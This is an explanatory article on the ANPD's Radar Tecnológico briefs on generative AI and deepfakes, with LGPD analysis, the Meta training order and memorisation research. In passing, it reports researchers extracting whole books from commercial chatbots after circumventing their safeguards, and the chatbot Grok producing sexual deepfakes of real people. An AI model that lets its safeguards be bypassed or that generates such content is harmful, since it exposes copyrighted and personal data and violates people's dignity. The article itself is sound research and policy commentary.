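# Radar Tecnológico: the Brazilian data protection agency's briefs on generative AI

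## Brazil's data protection agency and its Technology Radar series

The Radar Tecnológico ("Technology Radar", or the Radar) is a series of technical studies in which Brazil's data protection regulator, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD, National Data Protection Agency), explains emerging technologies and their risks for personal data. The ANPD launched the series in January 2024 and had published six issues by the end of July 2026. Two of them concern generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or video. No. 3 covers the technology in general, and no. 6 covers deepfakes, which are realistic media, made or altered with AI, that simulate a person's identity or actions. No known issue is devoted to the regulation of AI. The closest is a section of about fifteen pages in no. 6. The agency gave its advice on Brazil's pending AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in separate documents.

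### The agency and its powers

The agency's main job is to apply the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), Law 13,709 of 2018, Brazil's general data protection law. ANPD's annual report, the *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), begins the agency's history with a provisional measure of December 2018, a presidential act that has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress converts it into a statute. Congress did so in July 2019, but the regulator, then called the Autoridade (Authority), only began work in November 2020, when its first director-president took office. It was part of the Presidency of the Republic and had 36 appointed posts, and everyone who worked there was on loan from another public body. Its decisions were independent from the outset, but its budget and offices were not, and it became a legal entity separate from the Presidency only in 2022. That year a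 constitutional amendment also made the protection of personal data a fundamental right, as noted in a timeline for the Chamber of Deputies by the agency's director-president, Ortunho Junior (2025).

Three legal acts turned the Authority into an Agency. On 17 September 2025 the president issued Provisional Measure 1,317, which made the body a regulatory agency from that day. The Chamber of Deputies approved the measure on 9 February 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Provisional Measure No. 1.317 entered into force*, and it became Law 15,352 on 25 February. Presidência da República's *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026) also created 200 specialist posts, the agency's first permanent career staff. Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026) then set out the new structure and abolished the old Authority when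 it came into force on 8 April 2026. The initials stayed the same, but the full name on a document's cover roughly dates it. Radar no. 4 still has "Autoridade", while no. 5 has "Agência".

The decree lists 36 powers. The last twelve concern the Estatuto Digital da Criança e do Adolescente (Digital ECA), a 2025 law protecting children online, which the agency also enforces. Most of the others come from the LGPD. The agency writes regulations, inspects and audits those who use personal data, and hears petitions from people whose complaints to a company were not resolved. It can impose sanctions after a proceeding with a right of defence and appeal, and only it can impose those in the LGPD. Within the public administration, it has the final say on how to interpret the LGPD. Its directors can order preventive measures and set a daily fine for anyone who does not comply.

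The agency also has the much less forceful power to study data protection practice in Brazil and abroad, and the Radar falls under that power.

### The vocabulary of the LGPD

The Radar leaves a handful of legal terms undefined or defines them only in footnotes. A gym that lets its members in by fingerprint can illustrate them. The definitions of the basic terms follow *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Costa, Cebrian and colleagues, 2026), the English translation of no. 3.

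Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, such as a member's name and phone number. Some kinds count as sensitive: data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinion, trade union membership, health or sex life, and genetic or biometric data. The fingerprint is sensitive because it is biometric, unlike the phone number. The member is the data subject, the person whom the data concern. The gym is the controller, because it decides how and why to use the data. If a software company runs the entry system on the gym's behalf, that company is the processor. In the LGPD, "processing" covers every operation on the data, from collection to deletion, so storing the fingerprint is processing.

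Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, requires a legal basis for processing personal data. Article 7 lists the permitted grounds, and Article 11 has a separate list for sensitive data. A gym, for example, can hold a member's phone number because it needs the number to carry out the membership contract. To hold the member's fingerprint, which is sensitive data, it needs a ground in Article 11, such as the member's specific consent.

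A legal basis alone does not make the processing lawful. The controller must also respect a set of principles, and five of them recur in the briefs:

- Purpose. The controller needs a legitimate and specific aim and must tell the data subject what it is. "To open the turnstile" will do. "For future business needs" will not.
- Adequacy. What the controller does with the data has to fit the aim it announced. If the gym asked for phone numbers to warn people about cancelled classes, passing them to a shop that sells protein powder does not fit.
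- Necessity. The controller may use only the minimum that the aim requires. A gym has no need to know a member's religion, and if a plastic card opens the turnstile equally well, the case for taking fingerprints is weak.
- Transparency. Data subjects are entitled to clear, precise and easily accessible information, such as a notice at the front desk about who stores the fingerprints and for how long.
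- Accountability. The controller must be able to demonstrate that it complied. When a member leaves, the gym should have a record showing that it deleted the print.

All this is fairly easy for a gym to apply, because it knows whose data it holds and for what purpose. A developer who trains a model on billions of web pages usually knows neither, and much of no. 3 is about that difficulty.

### Six issues in two and a half years

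The agency launched the series on 29 January 2024 with an issue on smart cities (Cesar, 2024, *ANPD Launches A Publication That Covers Smart Cities And Other Innovations*). No. 2, on biometrics and facial recognition, came out on 24 June 2024. *Biometrics and Facial Recognition* (Semeraro and Montovani, 2024) summarises the issue's definition of biometric recognition, which covers bodily traits such as the iris and behaviour such as voice or gait. The issue draws examples from sectors including education and public security, according to Biometric Update's *Brazil’s data privacy regulator looks at biometrics and facial recognition*. No. 3, on generative AI, followed on 29 November 2024.

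*Neurotecnologias* (Machado, Franco and Alves, 2025), no. 4 in the series, appeared in June 2025. It covers neurotechnologies, devices and methods that interact with the brain and nervous system and, in doing so, process neural data. No. 5, *Mecanismos de aferição de idade*, is dated October 2025 and covers age assurance, the checking or estimating of an internet user's age. Its timing reflects the Digital ECA, passed the month before, under which providers of content unsuitable for minors can no longer rely on users to declare their own age (Oliveira, Salvio and Marrone Júnior, 2025). An English version came out on 27 February 2026, less than three weeks before the law took effect, and the agency presented it as support for the adjustments the law required (ANPD, 2026).

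The agency published no. 6, on deepfakes, on 29 July 2026. It has 163 pages, compared with 35 in the English version of no. 3. PPC Land's *Brazil bans paid ads for deepfakes in final 72 hours before elections* also gives the 163-page figure. As of early December 2026, no seventh issue is known. That would not be unusual, because although the agency calls the series periodic, the gaps between issues have ranged from about four to nine months.

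The format has been more consistent than the publication schedule. Nos. 3, 5 and 6 all begin with key concepts, move on to data protection and the Brazilian context, and close with prospects and final considerations. The General Coordination of Technology and Research (CGTP, from its Portuguese initials) produced the issues up to and including no. 5, and the Superintendency of Technological Innovation (Sitec) took over the work after the reorganisation of 2026. There is some continuity in the people involved. Lucas Costa dos Anjos, who headed CGTP in 2025, is among the administrators of no. 6, and Roseane Salvio is a co-author of both no. 5 and no. 6.

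### The four versions of no. 3

The generative AI issue has a more complicated publication history than the others, so it is easy to cite the wrong date for it. The technology unit wrote it in 2023 as an internal study to support other parts of the regulator. The Portuguese issue of 29 November 2024 was the first public version. On 19 December 2024 the unit published a condensed English adaptation, which ANPD (2024) described as part of its effort to strengthen Brazil's position in international data protection. A full English translation came only on 21 July 2026, and ANPD (2026) announced it the following week. The agency had translated the later issues first, with no. 5 appearing in February and no. 4, which ANPD (2026) announced, in May.

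The translation of no. 3 has "2026" on its title page, but according to an explanatory note at the front, the text dates from 2023, and parts of it, such as the section on prospects, may not reflect recent developments. The reference list includes a newspaper article of 30 January 2024 and a web page accessed on 17 April 2024, so work on the text evidently continued into 2024. No. 3 is best read as an account of generative AI between mid-2023 and early 2024.

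### What legal weight the briefs carry

None of the issues is binding. The series' standard note, as worded in Costa and colleagues, describes them as educational texts written "without the intention of exhausting the topics or establishing institutional positions". *Deepfakes* (Alkmin, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), no. 6 in the series, adds in its introduction that it is not normative guidance, an administrative decision or a conclusive statement by the agency on specific cases. *Beyond detection*, an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also says that no. 6 creates no new obligations.

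Lawyers still read the briefs closely. Furtado, in *What Brazil's ANPD expects from companies using generative AI*, calls no. 3 important but not binding. The reason, according to *Brazil’s ANPD Preliminary Study on Generative AI highlights the dual nature* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, is that no. 3 indicates how the regulator may come to interpret the LGPD, though it is not formal legal guidance.

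The agency's directors decide cases by absolute majority. They do not write the Radar, and its technical studies do not bind them. Some of the duties that the briefs describe already bind companies, however, because they come from the LGPD. A firm that copies personal data from websites without a legal basis breaks the law whether or not a Radar issue mentions the practice.

Unlike the Radar, the agency's regulations are binding. Before adopting one, the agency must hold a public consultation and a hearing and analyse the likely impact. The board then votes, and the resolution appears in the official gazette. *Nota Técnica 42* (2026), ANPD's review of its own rules, covers Resolution 2 of 2022 on small businesses and other small-scale users of data, Resolution 18 of 2024 on data protection officers and Resolution 19 of 2024 on international transfers, among others. It also covers the agency's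 guides, which are advisory but have a more official standing than the Radar. The board has approved one on how public bodies handle personal data. Another, on age assurance, was still at the public contribution stage. Radar No. 5 had covered age assurance months earlier, but the agency evidently did not regard it as a substitute for guidance.

Besides making regulations, the agency issues orders and sanctions against particular parties. The newsletter in which Cesar announced the first Radar issue, in February 2024, also reported sanctions against the national social security institute and the education department of the Federal District for breaches of the LGPD. In 2025 the agency ordered the parent company of World, a project that collects biometric data, to stop paying people for those data. Biometric Update's *Brazil data regulator gets agency status just in time* claims that the regulator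 did this without enforcement powers and gained them only with agency status, but the earlier sanctions show that it already had them.

The ANPD has dealt with deepfakes through both the Radar series and its enforcement work. In January 2026, half a year before no. 6, the federal deputy Erika Hilton filed a complaint that the chatbot Grok let users make sexual deepfakes from other people's pictures. The complaint went to the agency's enforcement unit, whose officials addressed it in a separate technical note.

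The agency could issue binding AI rules only through a regulation, which is a longer process. Artificial intelligence is item 7 on its regulatory agenda for 2025–2026, the list of rules it plans to work on. The agency compiled the responses to a public call for input on that item in a technical note (ANPD, 2025).

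## The generative AI issue, written in 2023 and published in 2024

No. 3 follows personal data through four stages in a generative AI system, which are collection and storage, processing, sharing, and deletion. Costa and colleagues mostly discuss these stages in the abstract, so an invented example may help. In 2022 Marina, a teacher in Recife, posted under her own name on a public patients' forum, recommending her neurologist and mentioning that she has epilepsy. Her name and her opinion of the neurologist are ordinary personal data, while her diagnosis is sensitive personal data.

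### Collection

A crawler, a program that moves from page to page copying what it finds, copies Marina's post from the forum. This kind of web scraping can be limited to collecting opinions at fixed intervals, or it can cover billions of pages.

The LGPD still applies to the post even though anyone can read it. Both the forum that displays the data and the developer that scrapes it have duties towards the people it describes. The developer needs a legal basis, under Article 7 for Marina's name and under Article 11 for her diagnosis. It must also respect good faith, purpose, adequacy and necessity, which Article 7 expressly extends to public data. Marina wrote to help other patients, which is a very different purpose from training a commercial chatbot.

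Costa and colleagues cite both articles but do not work out which grounds a scraper could use. Article 7 includes legitimate interest, which allows a controller to use data without asking, as long as the person's rights do not outweigh the controller's interest. Article 11 omits that ground and requires either consent or one of a closed set of situations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* lists these situations as legal obligations, public policy, studies by research bodies, health care, fraud prevention and a few others. None of them obviously fits a company training a chatbot. A developer might therefore be able to justify copying Marina's name but have no ground for copying what she wrote about her health.

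In 2024 Marina deletes the post. By then Common Crawl may have a copy. Common Crawl is a non-profit that regularly copies large parts of the web and offers the results for free. If it does have the post, developers who downloaded its collection have copies too, and they often mix that collection with books, articles and data they scraped themselves. Marina has lost control of the post, probably without knowing that anyone took it. The safeguard in no. 3 is to delete or anonymise personal data before training.

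### Training and generation

During training, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each part of an input counts towards the output. A large language model then writes by picking words that are probable given the words before them. This procedure does not check whether the result is true, which is why such models produce fluent falsehoods, called "hallucinations".

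One of the examples in no. 3 is a chatbot that screens résumés. Suppose a school uses one on Marina's application, and it writes that she left her last job after a seizure in class. The sentence is synthetic and false, but it is about her, and it can keep her from getting the job. Brazilian lawyers would say that it damages her "image-attribute", the honour and reputation that people associate with her, as opposed to her physical likeness.

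Costa and colleagues treat responsibility for this as an open question. Following the legal scholar Daniel Solove, they observe that whoever operates a model does not always intend what it generates. Intent may matter where liability depends on fault, but it matters less under strict liability.

The agency's enforcement officials have since taken a firmer position. In their note on the chatbot Grok, ANPD (2026), they treat synthetic content as personal data whenever it refers, directly or indirectly, to an identifiable person. Generating such content therefore counts as processing, and the LGPD applies in full. They also hold that the social network X is not a neutral party when a user gives Grok the command, because X deliberately built Grok into its platform. The case concerned sexualised images, but the point about synthetic content also covers a false sentence about Marina.

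### Sharing

A receptionist at the clinic uploads a report by Marina's neurologist to a public chatbot to get a summary in plain language. The chatbot's provider now has medical details that were never on the web. Costa and colleagues note that users often do not know the risks, or trust the system because it is useful. Depending on the context, someone who enters other people's data can become a controller or processor and take on the duties of that role.

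Radar Tecnológico no. 3 says that making users responsible for protecting the data "does not seem to be enough", and that developers should design systems that protect privacy in the prompt itself. It also criticizes the lack of clear information about what happens to prompts. One of its Brazilian examples points to a partial remedy. The Federal Court of Accounts runs its own writing assistant, ChatTCU, under a contract that guarantees the confidentiality of what staff type into it.

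Outputs can also be shared. If the school forwards the false screening result to another school, the chatbot's developer has little control over what happens next. Costa and colleagues want a clear chain of accountability among everyone involved, but concede that it would be hard to establish.

Finally, the developer may share the model, for example through an API, an interface that lets other companies build on it. A start-up might then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a special purpose. According to no. 3, sharing the model may also share personal data used in the original training.

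### Deletion

Marina now asks the developer to delete everything about her. The developer can remove her post from its training files. But the clinic's upload may be in a chat log, the false screening result is in the school's inbox, and someone may already have used either to refine a model.

Costa and colleagues say it is hard to tell when processing ends because the system generates new content, users keep adding data through prompts, and developers keep refining the model. A controller should stop processing when it has achieved its purpose, but it is not obvious when that happens for a model under constant refinement. If consent was the legal basis at all, withdrawing it raises the same problem, since Marina can do so only after the training has taken place. Everyone in the supply chain remains accountable until the data are definitively gone. Costa and colleagues call for "new approaches"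 to deletion but do not propose any.

One of the issue's examples is an assistant that Banco do Brasil was building for its customer service staff and planned to update continually using its interactions. This looks very similar to the continuous cycle that the previous chapter raises concerns about, but Radar Tecnológico describes the plan without discussing what would happen to customers' data.

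### Transparency and necessity

No. 3 discusses two of the LGPD's principles separately. On transparency, Costa and colleagues note that people like Marina seldom learn that someone has scraped their posts or put them in a training set. As a remedy, no. 3 proposes detailed technical documentation of which sources the developer used, how it combined and filtered them, and what it did to keep personal data out. The agency could check this documentation. It would also help Marina exercise her rights, because she cannot object to a use she doesn't know about.

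Necessity is harder to apply. As Costa and colleagues read it, a developer may train on billions of pages but has to take care beforehand that they contain no unnecessary personal data, and that none enters later through prompts and attachments. Marina's case is easy because a chatbot can learn Portuguese without knowing that she has epilepsy. It is harder to define the minimum for a model that is supposed to do almost anything. Future of Privacy Forum's *Brazil’s ANPD Preliminary Study on Generative AI* calls this an ongoing challenge for data protection generally. The agency evidently had no ready answer either, since the first question in its later call for public input was how to reconcile AI training with the necessity principle, as ANPD's *Nota Técnica 12* records.

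### Whether a model contains personal data

No. 3 is weakest in its account of what remains in a model after training. In the part on processing, Costa and colleagues write that models "do not process or store specific information", because their mathematical nature obscures the underlying data. Four pages later, they write that sharing a model tends to involve sharing the data "mathematically embedded" in it.

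If the weights contain Marina's diagnosis, everyone who downloads the model holds sensitive data about her and needs a legal basis under Article 11. She could ask each of them to delete it. If the weights do not contain it, her rights apply only to the training files and the outputs.

The two statements are partly compatible. A model does not store Marina's post in a table row under her name, but an outsider may still be able to extract it. Costa and colleagues themselves mention membership inference, which is working out whether a given record was in the training data, and model inversion, which is reconstructing such data from the model. Under Article 12 of the LGPD, anonymised data count as personal data if someone can reverse the anonymisation with reasonable efforts. Whether the data in a model are legally personal therefore depends on how hard they are to extract.

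European regulators disagreed about the same question in 2024. In July, the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that these models store no personal data. They break text into tokens, often fragments of words, and retain numerical relations between them. In the authority's view, neither the fragments nor the relations carry information about a particular person. On this view, Marina could demand correction or deletion of what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not of the model itself. Training a model unlawfully would also not by itself make it unlawful to use.

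The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view that December in its Opinion 28/2024. The Irish regulator had asked it when and how a model can count as anonymous, and what follows if the model was trained unlawfully (EDPB, 2025, Portuguese text). The Board answered that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must assess each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining that data through queries, is insignificant, given all the means someone could reasonably be expected to use.

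Later research fits the Board's position better, because it is hard to maintain that a model stores nothing specific when it can reproduce a novel. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely, although the models they tested had not memorised most books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted long passages from commercial chatbots, and in some cases nearly whole books after circumventing the safeguards.

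But a famous novel appears many times in a training set, while Marina's post may appear only once. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and found that each had a limited capacity for memorising. Once the training data exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less about individual examples and relied more on general patterns. So a large chatbot probably cannot recite Marina's post, but that is a guess about one post and one model, and under the Board's test, the developer would have to back it up.

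At least one developer treats the risk as real. According to ANPD, X told the agency that it takes measures against unintended responses from Grok, including those related to memorisation and model inversion. The English translation of no. 3, published in July 2026, kept both statements.

### The 2024 order against Meta

If Marina had posted on Facebook, a real case would have covered her. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its privacy policy, effective 26 June 2024, so that it could train generative AI on users' public posts. The consumer group Idec complained to the agency the same day, pointing out that Meta had told users in the EU and the United Kingdom about the change on 4 June, by email and in the app (Idec, 2024).

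On 2 July the agency's board ordered Meta to stop the processing immediately, following the reasoning in ANPD's *Voto 11* (2024), by director Miriam Wimmer. Meta would have to pay R$50,000 (about US$9,000) for each day it did not comply, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Faces Suspension of AI Data Training in Brazil*.

Meta had relied on legitimate interest, and according to Future of Privacy Forum, the agency objected for two reasons. First, posts and photographs can reveal a person's politics, religion or sexuality, which makes them sensitive data, and legitimate interest is not a valid ground for processing sensitive data. Second, even for ordinary data, the controller has to respect people's legitimate expectations, and users who had posted for friends and family, in some cases long before the change, could not have expected their posts to be used to train an AI model.

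The other grounds concerned how Meta introduced the change. Brazilian users received no notice and could learn of it only from Meta's privacy centre. They had to go through eight steps to reach the objection form. The LGPD also requires any processing of children's and adolescents' data to serve their best interests, and the policy did not explain how the training did so.

Meta asked the board to reconsider. On 10 July the board upheld the order because Meta had promised safeguards without giving dates or evidence, but gave Meta five more working days for a compliance plan. NDTV reported that Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil during the talks.

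On 30 August the agency accepted the plan and lifted the order, except for data on people under 18. These were the main terms:

- Meta would notify users by email and in the app at least 30 days before the new processing began.
- It would provide an easier objection form, open also to people without an account.
- It would explain the training more precisely in its privacy notice and banners, as Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan* records.
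- It would pseudonymise data before training, and guard against attempts to re-identify people.

The notices began to go out on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024).

These terms deal with notice and objection much better than with sensitive data. Pseudonymisation replaces a name with a code, but it doesn't remove the health information in a post about epilepsy. The agency held that the use of legitimate interest for AI training needed further examination, and left that to the main inspection. The inspection had not ended when ANPD (2025) dealt with requests from Idec and the children's rights group Instituto Alana to take part in it. The August decision also left unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilian posts before the order and what should happen to those data if it had, which is a real case of the deletion problem described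 in no. 3.

The Meta case is an incomplete test of the scraping argument, because Meta was using posts on its own platforms. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the initial order did not address whether data from elsewhere on the web would call for a different assessment. The agency's inquiry into X, open since July 2024 according to Agência Brasil, also concerns a company's use of its own users' posts. A court injunction in November 2026 came closer to addressing scraping. Pires (2026), in *Liminar impede Meta de coletar dados de sites jornalísticos*, reported that it stops Meta from collecting data from news sites for AI training. It also suspends a contract clause that required users to authorise the collection to keep a social media account.

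### Two outside readings

The Future of Privacy Forum and the IAPP article present no. 3 differently. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as a preliminary study that balances rights with innovation. The think tank starts from Articles 1 and 2 of the LGPD, which protect fundamental rights and name economic and technological development among the law's foundations, and it describes the benefits of ChatTCU and the other Brazilian projects. In the IAPP article, Furtado, a partner at the law firm Opice Blum, writes for companies that want to know what the regulator expects. He says each stage carries risks that an organisation must manage under the LGPD.

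Furtado's reading fits the passages on scraping, where Costa and colleagues restate existing duties. It fits less well where issue no. 3 discusses liability for false output or the end of processing, because it gives companies little to comply with there. "Preliminary study" seems a better description of those passages. The Future of Privacy Forum reports the passages on mathematics hiding the training data and on data embedded in the model, but does not mention the tension between them.

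### What has aged

The legal analysis has held up better than the technical chapters, some of which were already weak when published. Costa and colleagues name two main approaches to generative AI, generative adversarial networks and generative pre-trained transformers. They leave out diffusion models, which turn random noise into images step by step and already powered popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion in 2022. They also describe "general purpose" AI as a long way off, though their own footnote cites the European Parliament's view that ChatGPT is an example of it. The EU's AI Act uses the term for models that already exist, so readers who go from no. 3 to that law may be confused.

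Generative models were then poor at mathematical problems with only one correct answer, and in the section on prospects Costa and colleagues expected improvements in Q-learning to change that. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. Reinforcement learning did help, though not always in that form. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used a different reinforcement learning algorithm for its 2025 reasoning model, R1. In September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours.

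## The deepfakes issue of 2026

No. 6 deals with a single use of generative AI. Alkmin and colleagues surveyed articles, technical documents and reports from 2017, when the word "deepfake" was first used, to 2026. An anonymous Reddit user popularised the word by sharing code that put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. "Deep" refers to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Much of the issue explains the technology to general readers, but Alkmin and colleagues also take positions on legal questions that no. 3 left open, especially on what a developer may do with faces and voices that people have posted online.

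### What counts as a deepfake

Researchers do not agree on a definition of deepfakes. Alkmin and colleagues start from the idea of a hyper-realistic simulation of a person's identity or actions, and borrow a scheme from Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), who reviewed 826 scientific articles. The scheme sorts deepfakes by where the identity comes from. Software can put one person's face on another's body, as in a video that gave the actress Alison Brie the face of Jim Carrey. It can also alter a real person, for example by changing their age or expression, or invent someone who does not exist. No. 6 covers all of these, but only where someone uses them intending to harm the public.

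Alkmin and colleagues do not keep to that last condition. Their section on harmless uses includes "posthumous deepfakes", such as a Brazilian television advert that recreated the late singer Elis Regina. Readers have to tell from context whether a passage is about the technique or its abuse.

Invented people also fit awkwardly within a data protection agency's remit. "Dona Maria", an AI-generated older woman who comments on Brazilian politics as if she were an ordinary citizen, can mislead voters without imitating a real person. The LGPD applies to such a character mainly through the real people whose pictures were used to train the model. Alkmin and colleagues make that point about synthetic images of child abuse, but not about Dona Maria.

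Simpler edits, called "cheapfakes" or "shallowfakes", use ordinary software rather than deep learning to cut a recording, change its speed or present it in a false context. Routine corrections of colour or background noise are not deepfakes either, because they leave the recording's meaning intact. A rule that covered only deepfakes would miss cheapfakes, which Alkmin and colleagues concede may be the more frequent danger. Specialists spot cheapfakes easily, but they spread fast enough to fool thousands of people.

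### Generation and detection

The technical chapter fills a gap in no. 3 by covering diffusion models, which now produce the most realistic images. It also explains other methods. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images and another classifies images as real or fake, and training continues until the second does little better than chance. An autoencoder compresses a face into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the face from them, so a face-swapping system can reproduce one person's expression with another person's features. Neural radiance fields reconstruct a head in three dimensions from flat pictures, which keeps the fake consistent as the head turns. Voice-cloning systems learn a person's rhythm and intonation from recordings that are sometimes only a few seconds long.

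Detection is less reliable. One system in the literature reached 94% accuracy, but detectors do worse on low-quality files and on methods that were not in their training data. Moraes and Batista (2025) tried three online tools, and all gave uncertain results even on genuine material such as an episode of the old sitcom *Chaves*. Alkmin and colleagues therefore want human experts to check the results. They also recommend provenance standards such as C2PA, which record a file's origin and edits.

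### When a posted video becomes sensitive data

Chapter 4 applies data protection law to all this. Suppose that Marina, the teacher in the earlier example, posts a video to welcome her new pupils. Following Mussalo, Gain and Hotti (2018), Alkmin and colleagues distinguish four kinds of data:

- Provided data are what she knowingly hands over, here the video itself.
- Observed data are what a system records automatically, such as her clicks on the site.
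- Derived data come from simple calculations on other data, such as the number of videos she posts each month.
- Inferred data come from complex analysis that looks for correlations, such as a guess about her health or her politics.

People tend to know less about the kinds of their data further down this list. Marina knows about the video, but probably not about the numerical profile of her voice that someone could compute from it.

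According to a table in no. 6, facial, vocal and gestural patterns are sensitive biometric data when someone processes them to identify, authenticate or single out a person. On this view, a video is not biometric data merely because Marina appears in it. Cloning her voice plausibly meets the test, since the aim is to reproduce what sets her apart from other people. Training a general image model on millions of faces is a harder case, because the developer may not care who she is. The introduction to no. 6 is less precise and describes any manipulation of faces and voices as involving sensitive data.

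The video can reach a developer in several ways. Alkmin and colleagues number the routes up to five but describe only four:

- web scraping
- ready-made datasets, such as VoxCeleb, which has more than 100,000 samples of human speech
- apps that ask people for selfies or recordings, with or without valid consent
- leaks and hacked accounts

Developers then pass on datasets and trained models, often across borders, so Marina has little chance of tracing her video.

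She made it public herself, and Article 7 of the LGPD waives consent for data that people have manifestly made public, though the law's principles still apply. For Alkmin and colleagues, the central question is whether the new use fits the original purpose and the person's legitimate expectation. A parent could easily meet that test when forwarding the welcome video to another parent, but a company training a voice-cloning tool on it would not. They hold that nobody should use data from social media or job applications for unforeseen purposes unconnected with that context. No. 3 had listed purpose and good faith among a scraper's duties but did not state this limit as clearly.

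### The CommonPool audit

Alkmin and colleagues rely on an audit of DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, as evidence that scraped training sets contain personal data. They say the auditors examined only about 0.1% of it, which would be roughly 13 million pairs. The auditors found thousands of personal documents, including passports, credit cards and driving licences, as well as clearly identifiable faces. They also found résumés and job applications with details such as race, disability and home address.

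Alkmin and colleagues appear to get one number wrong. Directly after the passage on résumés, they write that the full dataset may contain hundreds of millions of records of this kind. Hong, Hutson and colleagues, who audited the dataset, estimate in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) that at least 136,000 images show résumés. They also estimate that the dataset's blurring tool missed at least 100 million faces, and Alkmin and colleagues probably confused the two figures. Alkmin and colleagues cite a 2026 version of the paper, but it is very unlikely that a revision raised the résumé estimate more than a thousandfold. Their general point still holds, because 136,000 résumés contain a lot of personal data.

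No. 6 leaves out most of what the audit explains about how the data spread. CommonPool is a table of links and captions that its curators took from Common Crawl's snapshots of 2014 to 2022. They released it with a script that downloads each picture from its original site, so everyone who uses the script scrapes the web again. The script blurs faces by default, but users can switch the blurring off, and the coordinates used for blurring also show users where the faces are. The curators meant the dataset for academic research, but the table's licence allows commercial use. The DataComp datasets had 2.2 million downloads when Hong and colleagues wrote.

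People can ask for removal only if they know they are in the dataset, and even that may not be enough. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a similar collection, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

Hong and colleagues could not tell whether any popular commercial model was trained on CommonPool, because companies often keep their training data secret. The audit is therefore good evidence of what scraping collects, but weaker evidence about any particular deepfake tool.

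### Legal bases and principles

No. 3 left open which legal bases a scraper could use, and Alkmin and colleagues partly answer that question. They consider consent unworkable for mass collection because it has to be free, informed and tied to a specific purpose. Legitimate interest, as in the Meta case, is not available for sensitive data. That rules out the two most obvious grounds for training on biometric data, but they do not say which of the remaining grounds a developer could use. The natural conclusion, though they do not state it, is that a company scraping faces and voices for a cloning tool will usually have no legal basis.

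The issue interprets the data protection principles more strictly than the legal bases. Scraping for training typically conflicts with transparency and purpose, as no. 3 had already suggested. It also defeats the principle of free access, because people cannot ask to see their data if they do not know that a developer has them. Large collections raise security concerns because they increase the risk of leaks, and weak safeguards against fraud and extortion violate the principle of prevention. Accountability also suffers because the production chain involves many parties and countries.

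Alkmin and colleagues argue less convincingly that deepfakes breach the principle of non-discrimination because fraud and fake pornography fall hardest on older people, adolescents and women. But the LGPD's principle forbids processing for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes, and a fraudster who clones a grandson's voice mostly wants money. The section on principles mentions necessity, a major difficulty in no. 3, only in passing, and how much data a model may use is still an open question.

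For higher-risk uses, such as those involving biometric data or children, Alkmin and colleagues recommend fuller documentation, limited retention, access controls and, where appropriate, a data protection impact report.

Alkmin and colleagues are also firmer in no. 6 about what remains in a trained model, on which no. 3 was inconsistent. They write that turning data into abstract mathematical representations makes direct identification harder but "does not eliminate the risk of re-identification". They later add that models can memorise training data and carry the risk into other systems built on them. This fits the extraction research much better than no. 3's denial did. But they describe only a risk, and do not say when a model itself counts as personal data or whether Marina could demand its deletion.

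### The evidence on harm

No. 6 states that pornography made up 98% of deepfakes in circulation up to 2023. The figure comes from one report by Security Hero, which covered 95,820 videos, 85 dedicated channels and 100 websites. No. 6 acknowledges in a footnote that Security Hero is not an academic or scientific body, but defends the citation on the ground that researchers and regulators use the report widely. This defence is weak because wide use doesn't improve the sample. A count of videos on dedicated channels and sites will miss a cloned voice in a private WhatsApp message. The figure may well be right for the places Security Hero looked at, but it is weak evidence about deepfakes in general. Chapter 4 repeats it without the footnote's caveat.

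There is better evidence that women and girls are the main victims of sexual deepfakes. SaferNet Brasil, an online safety organisation, documented at least 16 cases in schools across ten states between 2023 and 2025, with 72 victims and 57 perpetrators. In one case in Mato Grosso, four pupils made fake images of more than 30 people, including a teacher. These numbers are small and surely incomplete, but they come from known incidents.

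Fraud is the other large category. One gang used fake videos of celebrities, including the model Gisele Bündchen, to advertise products that never arrived, and police traced more than R$20 million through its accounts. Such schemes often take only a small sum from each victim, so few people report them. Deepfakes can also fool banks' facial checks, and some children use them to get past the age checks described in no. 5.

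### Rules against a technique and rules against a harm

A law can define deepfakes by how people make them or by the harm they cause. The DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, a 2019 US bill that never became law, defined them by technique, as technological representations substantially derived from a person's speech or conduct. Alkmin and colleagues prefer rules aimed at harm, because techniques change faster than parliaments can legislate and it is often hard to establish which tool produced a file.

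They find this approach in most of the laws now in force, which follow three patterns:

- Labelling. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires those who use an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial.
- Electoral bans. South Korea forbids deepfake videos for campaign purposes from 90 days before an election until election day.
- Criminal offences. In 2025 the United Kingdom passed a law against creating or requesting fake intimate images of people without their consent.

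The grouping is a little loose. A labelling duty also applies to harmless deepfakes, and South Korea's ban also covers flattering ones.

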